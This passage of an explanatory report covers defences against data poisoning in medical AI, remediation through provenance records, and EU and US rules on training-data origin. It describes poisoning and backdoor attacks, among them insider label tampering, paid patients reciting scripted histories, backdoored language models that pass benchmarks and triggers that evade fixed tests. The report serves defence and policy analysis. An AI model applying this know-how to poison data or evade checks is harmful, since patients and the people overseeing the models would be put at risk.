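| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE and EPIC stopped the attack equally often, but EPIC discarded 40% of the training data. Deep k-NN removed only 225 of 50,000 images, yet accuracy fell by almost five points. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so something else about the training probably differed.

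SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisons, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. The upper end of that range would be hard for a hospital to accept. Han and colleagues did not test medical images and warn that SAGE may do worse on them. They also left open how well it would work against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons unlike one another.

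Han and colleagues generated the poisons themselves, so they knew which images were clean. A hospital would still need an expert to find out, even with a provenance record, but the record can make the expert's work much easier. If it leads back to the hospital's original scan and the biopsy result, the expert can compare the files and confirm the diagnosis instead of searching for invisible changes. The record also helps in choosing a varied set of clean examples. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took equal numbers of clean examples from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the examples at random. A medical developer would presumably need verified examples of every disease, and probably from every type of scanner.

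Esfandiari and colleagues test for poisoning using past data instead of individually verified examples. The source must have been clean at some point, and the test checks for statistical signs that someone has poisoned it since. They prove that the test detects effective trigger attacks more reliably than guessing, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. This is a weak guarantee, although their results on road signs and everyday photographs were much better. Dated, signed copies of a hospital's data would let a developer confirm which copy is older, but somebody would still have to establish that the older copy was clean.

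### Removing everything from one source

Provenance also helps after an attack. Suppose a hospital discovers that one annotator has been changing labels since March. With complete records, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Find every label that the annotator assigned since March, including copies in merged datasets.
2. Find every model trained on those labels.
3. Withdraw these models, or go back to a version from before March.
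4. Correct or remove the labels and retrain.
5. Test the new model on verified cases of the affected diseases.

If each label didn't include the annotator's name, the developer would have to recheck or discard everything from the hospital. Some of the false labels would also remain in other collections if there were no record of merged datasets.

Deleting poisoned records isn't enough once a model has learned from them. Further training on good data may not help either. Esfandiari and colleagues cite research in which continued training could not remove the errors from a partially poisoned model. The safest remedy is to restart training from a point before the poisoned data was introduced.

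Developers can reduce the retraining needed to remove bad data by saving the model at intervals. If they train on five equally large batches in sequence and the third turns out to be bad, they can return to the model saved after the second batch and repeat only the fourth and fifth. They then retrain on 40% of the data, instead of the 80% needed to start over. However, training usually works better when the data are mixed, and a model trained in sequence may lose some of what it learned from the first hospitals' data.

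Backups must also date from before the attack. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect a poisoning attack. If a hospital deletes its backups after 90 days, every copy it has by then will contain the poison. The estimate rests on expert judgement because there are no documented attacks to calculate it from, but even a four-month delay would cause the same problem.

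### Are 100 to 500 samples enough?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that an attacker needs only 100 to 500 poisoned samples to compromise a healthcare AI system, however large the training set is. They base this on 41 earlier studies and carried out no attacks themselves. Their leading example is a hypothetical radiology model trained on a million images. An insider adds 250 poisoned images, or 0.025%, and the model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

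The evidence comes mostly from outside medicine. Of the five studies the article's introduction cites for the claim, two are about fine-tuning language models, two are about backdoors in general image models, and one, by Souly and colleagues, is about gibberish and other triggers. A table in the article lists medical uses such as radiology and clinical documentation beside the results, but the study conditions it lists are mostly standard benchmarks for text and everyday photographs.

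Abtahi and colleagues write that a successful attack on an image model takes about 200 to 400 poisoned samples, whether the model was trained on 10,000 images or a million. This claim is especially hard to support because the backdoor study they cite, by Gu and colleagues, used collections of handwritten digits and traffic signs far smaller than a million images.

Medical experiments don't establish whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned records or their share of the dataset. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) reports that a backdoor in patient records worked more often as the share of poisoned data rose. That result fits either explanation, because a larger share also means a larger number when the dataset's size stays the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the number of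 poisoned records constant and add clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

A few hundred poisoned samples also aren't always enough for an attack to succeed. Without any defence, one attack that Han and colleagues tested succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials with 500 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, and in 30% with 250 on Tiny ImageNet. Abtahi and colleagues give a typical success rate of at least 60%. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet used no trigger.

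The larger problem is that the hypothetical case has no rare trigger, so correctly labelled images counteract the false ones, just as accurate text counteracts false claims about vaccines. Suppose that, in a set of a million chest images, 50,000 come from the group that the insider targets, and 2% of those show early lung cancer. The model then learns from 1,000 correct examples as well as the 250 false ones, and may well still find most of the cancers. If the group had only 100 correctly labelled cancers, the insider would probably succeed. The success of such an attack depends on the number of false examples relative to correct ones.

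Abtahi and colleagues instead explain the constant number by repetition. A model that goes through its training data three to five times has 750 to 1,250 total exposures to 250 poisoned samples, which they consider enough regardless of the other data. But the model also trains on each unpoisoned cancer case three to five times, so repetition doesn't change the ratio of poisoned to clean samples.

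Their practical warning is still sound, because nobody has shown that a large medical dataset dilutes poison to a safe level. Their figures also show how source records could help. They describe 250 poisoned samples among 20,000 contributions from one of 50 institutions, and call these invisible to statistical detection because they make up 0.025% of the whole dataset. But they make up 1.25% of that institution's data. If one technician supplied 1,000 of the 20,000 images, including all the poisoned ones, a quarter of that technician's images would be poisoned. An auditor who checked twenty of them at random would almost certainly find at least one poisoned image, provided the auditor could recognise it.

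### Insiders with ordinary access

Abtahi and colleagues assume that the insider in these scenarios has a job that already lets them add data, such as radiology technician, pathology worker or research coordinator, but has no access to the model or the training software.

The most elaborate scenario Abtahi and colleagues describe requires no insider. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit doctors over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. Transcription software enters these histories into the patient records, and the hospital later trains its models on those records. Abtahi and colleagues put the payments at $20,000 to $200,000. Every record would have a real doctor, a real visit and a valid signature. They rate their confidence in this scenario as low and know of no precedent, and an attacker would also have to keep hundreds of people quiet.

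Against these threats, Abtahi and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

| Layer | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Comparing the answers of several models, regular performance audits |
| Active defence | Robust averaging in federated learning, adversarial training |
| Policy and governance | Mandatory tests, gradual introduction of new models, plans for incidents |
| Architecture and design | Differential privacy, built-in medical rules, vetting of suppliers |

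The first layer relies on MEDLEY, a framework that two of the article's four authors helped develop. It runs several different models on the same patient and preserves their disagreements instead of averaging them. Some disagreement is normal, since radiologists disagree with one another on about 3% to 5% of cases according to the article, so MEDLEY looks for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it against poisoning in a hospital. Its false alarm rate is also unknown.

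MEDLEY can detect poisoning only if some of the models are unaffected. If three companies trained their models on the same public scans, all three models could make the same mistake and agree. A hospital would need provenance records for each model's training data to know whether the models' agreement is evidence that they are right.

Built-in medical rules have a different limit, which is that they catch only impossible results. One example in the article is a program for orthodontists that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements, so a poisoned model that produced an impossible face would be easy to catch. No rule of anatomy would flag a missed tumour, because a scan with no tumour is anatomically possible.

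### When privacy gets in the way of tracing

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws such as HIPAA (the US law on health information) and the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) make poisoning harder to trace. To discover that hundreds of actors are reciting similar stories, a hospital would have to compare identifiable records across patients, and many hospitals avoid this for fear of breaking the rules. The abstract makes this obstacle sound more severe than the detailed discussion does. Both laws allow some processing for security and health care operations, and Abtahi and colleagues describe the difficulties as operational hurdles that hospitals can overcome.

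The argument is strongest for attacks by patients. A developer can trace false labels to an annotator, or altered scans to a machine, using only a stable code for each, and the hospital can keep the list of names.

Federated learning also makes tracing harder. A server that receives each hospital's updates separately can identify which hospital sent a suspicious one, but secure aggregation prevents this. Each hospital could keep its own signed list of the records used in each round of training. An auditor inside the hospital could then search for the cause without sending patient data to anyone.

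### What strict checks throw away

Every defence that excludes data can also exclude legitimate data. A small clinic may have an old scanner that can't sign images and no employee who knows how to manage a signing key. Suppose a developer has 20,000 scans, 100 of which show a rare disease. Small clinics supplied 2,000 of the scans without signatures, including 60 that show the disease. A rule that admits only signed scans would remove 10% of all the scans but 60% of those that show the disease.

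The developer may not notice the harm an overly strict check causes, because overall accuracy can stay high despite it, as it can with targeted poisoning.

An attacker could cause this loss on purpose and make the model worse, even when the source checks work as designed. Changing a single bit in each of a clinic's files makes every hash check fail, and a program that automatically discards such files will then delete the clinic's contribution. This requires no knowledge of machine learning. Stealing the clinic's signing key could have a similar effect, because the developer would no longer know which files signed with that key to trust. An attacker could also plant obvious errors in a clinic's data so that a source score excludes the whole clinic.

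Developers can reduce this risk by setting doubtful files aside instead of deleting them, and asking the clinic to send them again. They should also count exclusions by hospital and by disease. If one clinic suddenly accounts for most of the failed hash checks, someone may be targeting it.

Unsigned data could still enter the training set after an inspection. If a share *p* of a clinic's labels is wrong and an expert rechecks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about

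1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 40 of 2,000 scans have wrong labels, rechecking 100 at random gives an 87% chance of finding at least one. With only five wrong labels, the chance is 22%, and those five could matter a great deal if they all involve the same rare disease. A small clinic may benefit more from rechecking every rare case than from taking a random sample.

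## What regulators require about the origin of medical training data

Developers who verify their suppliers and recheck labels mostly do so by choice. From August 2028, European law will require developers of many AI medical devices to document where their training data came from. In the United States, most of the specific advice about training data is voluntary.

Regulators in the United States and Europe ask developers to document where data came from much more often than they ask them to verify it.

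### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the 2024 AI Act, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in products that need a safety assessment by an outside body. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients is usually high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to have data governance practices that cover "data collection processes and the origin of data", as well as labelling, cleaning, possible biases and gaps in the data. If the data are personal, the developer also has to consider the original purpose of collection, which for a hospital scan is usually treatment.

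Before selling a system, the developer must also prepare technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Its passage on data, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers the provenance of the training datasets, how the developer obtained and selected them, and how they were labelled. These items overlap with the checklist that both Kaggle datasets failed.

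Article 10 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It does not explicitly ban data of unknown origin or explicitly require developers to authenticate a source. But an honest developer would struggle to justify an untraceable dataset, because they can hardly show that it is representative without knowing who the patients were. The completeness requirement is less helpful, because an invented table can easily be complete.

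Article 15, on cybersecurity, covers data poisoning. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15* requires developers to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 15* sounds stricter because it omits "where appropriate", but the summary isn't legally binding.

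The passage on poisoning doesn't mention hashes or signatures, so a developer could argue that a signed manifest is appropriate or that filtering is enough. Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, reviewed the rules for AI that reads medical images and found that developers can comply through a wide range of measures, some much more effective than others.

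### Who has to comply, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the law.

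Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes the extra time for medical device companies as welcome. The law firm Freshfields advises companies to use it productively, since the underlying obligations haven't changed.

A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before August 2028 can keep selling that type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A stroke program trained on untraceable data could therefore stay on the market for years. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include programs made for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

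The Commission could also narrow the duties themselves. By 2 August 2027, it has to specify which requirements it will limit because other product laws offer at least equal protection. Articles 10 and 15 are among the candidates, but the European Union allows a limit only if overall protection stays the same. To limit the duty to document data origin, the Commission would have to find an equivalent in the medical device rules.

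A second possible change comes from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the medical device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to the part of that list where Articles 10 and 15 don't apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, their data requirements would instead depend on what lawmakers wrote into the device rules.

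Small companies may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the assessors must accept. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will decide what the form contains, including how much companies must report about provenance.

### A label for European health data

The European Health Data Space, a separate EU law adopted in 2025, lets researchers and companies apply for health data. Its data quality and utility label describes a dataset's source, completeness, accuracy, time period and population. The label also covers merging with other datasets, so it could help developers avoid the hidden overlaps that spoiled tests of COVID-19 models.

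The label is compulsory for datasets collected with public funding and optional for others. The organisation that holds the data fills it in. If a health data access body, the public office that handles applications, has reason to doubt a label, it must assess the dataset and can revoke the label.

The application process may protect developers better than the label does. The access body obtains the data from the organisation that holds them, and the developer uses them in a secure computing environment. This comes close to source authentication, because a public office knows which organisation supplied the files. The process would still not catch a wrong diagnosis in a hospital's records.

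Most of the rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029, more than seven months after the AI Act's duties for medical devices begin. In the meantime, developers may have to document data without the system that would make its origin easiest to establish.

### Law and advice in the United States

By law, companies need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell many AI devices, but the details of what to tell the FDA about training data are mostly in draft guidance. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page draft from January 2025, which recommends managing an AI device throughout its life, from development to use. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says the draft covers both what companies should submit and how they should design and maintain their devices.

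The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices recommends that companies describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data. It also lists data poisoning among the security threats to these devices. The guidance was still a draft in February 2026, when the FDA had the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which has lower priority than the A-list.

A final version of the guidance would still be advice. Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Companies have good reason to follow them anyway, because FDA reviewers work from the same documents. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA in 2025* (2025) advises companies to treat even drafts as signals when planning products.

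The FDA has finalized a separate AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan describes in advance how a company will modify a device and assess the result. If the FDA accepts a plan to retrain a model, the company can make the planned changes without a new application each time. The company could then train on data from a new source without another review, unless the plan restricts its data sources.

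US law is firmer on device cybersecurity. Since 2023, makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's guidance on meeting these requirements is, again, a recommendation. The component list wouldn't reveal an untraceable dataset, because patient data isn't software and a company could list every component correctly without mentioning the data that trained its model.

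### Advice from the security agencies

The most specific advice on source checks is in *AI Data Security*, written jointly by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include operators of critical infrastructure, including US hospitals. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it.

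The agencies want the original data signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. Provenance records should go into a signed database with a ledger like VAMP's. If someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version should get its own entry. The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop and audit the database.

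They also recommend that, before any of this starts, developers check "as much as possible" that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material, and then sign it on arrival. That signature is the developer's own, so it doesn't authenticate the supplier.

The agencies advise developers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a supplier's data are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" weakens this promise, because a supplier who has never checked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. A more useful certificate would state what the supplier checked for, how many records it checked and what it found.

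Some of the other advice fits poorly with what researchers have found:

| Advice in *AI Data Security* | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Trust a web image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites | Copies of one file can look like independent sources, as the Kaggle stroke dataset did |
| Fill in missing documentation from reference data or trusted third parties | Published papers gave several contradictory origins for the stroke dataset |
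| Add clean data to outnumber the poison | Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text didn't stop their backdoors |
| Suspect an attack if performance changes abruptly, and natural drift if it changes slowly | An attacker can also degrade a model slowly |

The agencies recommend the third point only when the poisoned examples are few. But the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues were few by any ordinary standard. Those experiments came out months after the guidance, so the agencies couldn't have taken them into account.

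They are more cautious about text and images collected by web crawlers. They consider lists of trusted websites ad hoc and insufficient, and advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled datasets for now.

### A stroke model trained on a public download

Suppose a small company downloads a table of stroke patients from a public repository, trains a risk calculator on it and wants to sell the calculator to hospitals. The repository page names no hospital and describes the source as confidential. These are the demands the company would face:

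| Rules | Status | What the company would have to provide | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Law, from August 2028 for medical devices | Data origin, collection and labelling, plus appropriate protection against poisoning | Usually a notified body |
| European Health Data Space | Law, mostly from March 2029 | Nothing, if it got the table elsewhere | Nobody, for this table |
| FDA review | Law, with advice on data still in draft in February 2026 | Evidence that the device is safe and works, ideally with a description of the data | FDA reviewers |
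| *AI Data Security* | Advice | Provenance records, hashes, signatures and a check before training | The company itself |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government authorises to assess products. For medical devices, these bodies will assess compliance with Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act together with the device's general safety. The Omnibus keeps their powers under the Act to see the training data where necessary, ask for further evidence or tests, and require retraining if the data don't meet the standard.

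If the company writes "source unknown", the notified body has good reason to ask how it knows that the patients resemble those in the hospitals that would use the calculator. FDA reviewers could ask the same, and the company might have to start again with better data. The documentation duty will probably do the most good here, because it forces somebody to try to find out where the data came from before the product is on sale. Most of the Kaggle papers were apparently written and reviewed without anyone asking.

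Suppose a company falsely names three hospitals as the source of its training data. The AI Act provides for fines for giving false information, but someone has to notice it first. An assessor could call the hospitals or ask for their data supply contracts, but Article 10 doesn't require anyone to do so. An assessor who only reads the documentation would probably miss the lie.

A statistician with access to the table might still notice suspicious patterns, as Gibson and colleagues did in the Kaggle data.

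The company might also copy a false origin from a published paper in good faith. Written agreements with suppliers may not help. The Omnibus requires developers to agree with suppliers of models, tools and components on the information they need, but mostly exempts people who publish these products under a free and open-source licence. The provision doesn't name datasets, so it isn't clear that the uploader would have had to answer questions even without the exemption.

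Most of the 125 Kaggle studies would fall outside these rules because their authors published papers and didn't sell products, so journals decided whether the work was acceptable.

No regulator appears to have published a decision refusing or withdrawing a medical AI device because of the origin of its training data. European regulators can't yet make such a decision under Article 10. FDA reviewers may have asked companies about unexplained datasets, but outsiders rarely see these exchanges, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence of how thorough the reviews are.

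### Should poisoning tests be mandatory?

Abtahi and colleagues, who listed mandatory tests among their defences, think rules like the AI Act's should go further. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi says the Act "helps, but it won't solve everything on its own". Its requirements to monitor products and report serious incidents make it easier to respond to an attack. He argues that prevention is harder because the damage may take months or years to become visible.

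There is a good economic argument for a legal duty to check training data. A hospital that buys a model usually can't inspect the data, so it can't easily reward a careful developer with a higher price. A developer who pays for tests may lose customers to a cheaper rival. The hospital can't rely on the usual benchmarks to reveal bad data either, since the poisoned language models at New York University passed them.

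Designing the test is difficult. To catch wrong diagnoses that occur without a trigger, a regulator could require testing on verified cases of each disease. A model that misses 10% of patients with a disease has less than a 5% chance of a perfect score on 29 randomly chosen cases. If the model misses only 1%, the tester needs 299 cases for the same confidence. For a rare disease, nobody may have that many verified scans, and a small company could hardly afford to collect them.

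Backdoors are even harder to find by testing. If a trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers, and a tester trying a thousand every second would need about 32 years to try them all. More efficient searches exist, but a backdoored model could easily pass a fixed official test, particularly if the attacker knows how the test works. Hospitals might then trust the model more than if it had no certificate.

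Parchmann and colleagues conclude that technical protection against malicious changes to medical data isn't yet good enough, and that attacks and defences change too quickly for developers to be sure of staying compliant. This weakens the case for prescribing one test, since a law could make it mandatory just as attackers learned to evade it. It also weakens the case for letting developers choose, because they face the same technical limits with less scrutiny.

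A regulator could reasonably start with requirements that have checkable results. It could require developers to report accuracy for each disease on data from a source not used in training, and assessors could contact a random sample of the named sources. Developers could also run a drill in which an outsider secretly plants false labels in a copy of the training data. If the developer's checks found 30 of 40 planted labels, the regulator would know that they caught 75% of that kind of error, but not how well they would work against a subtler attacker.
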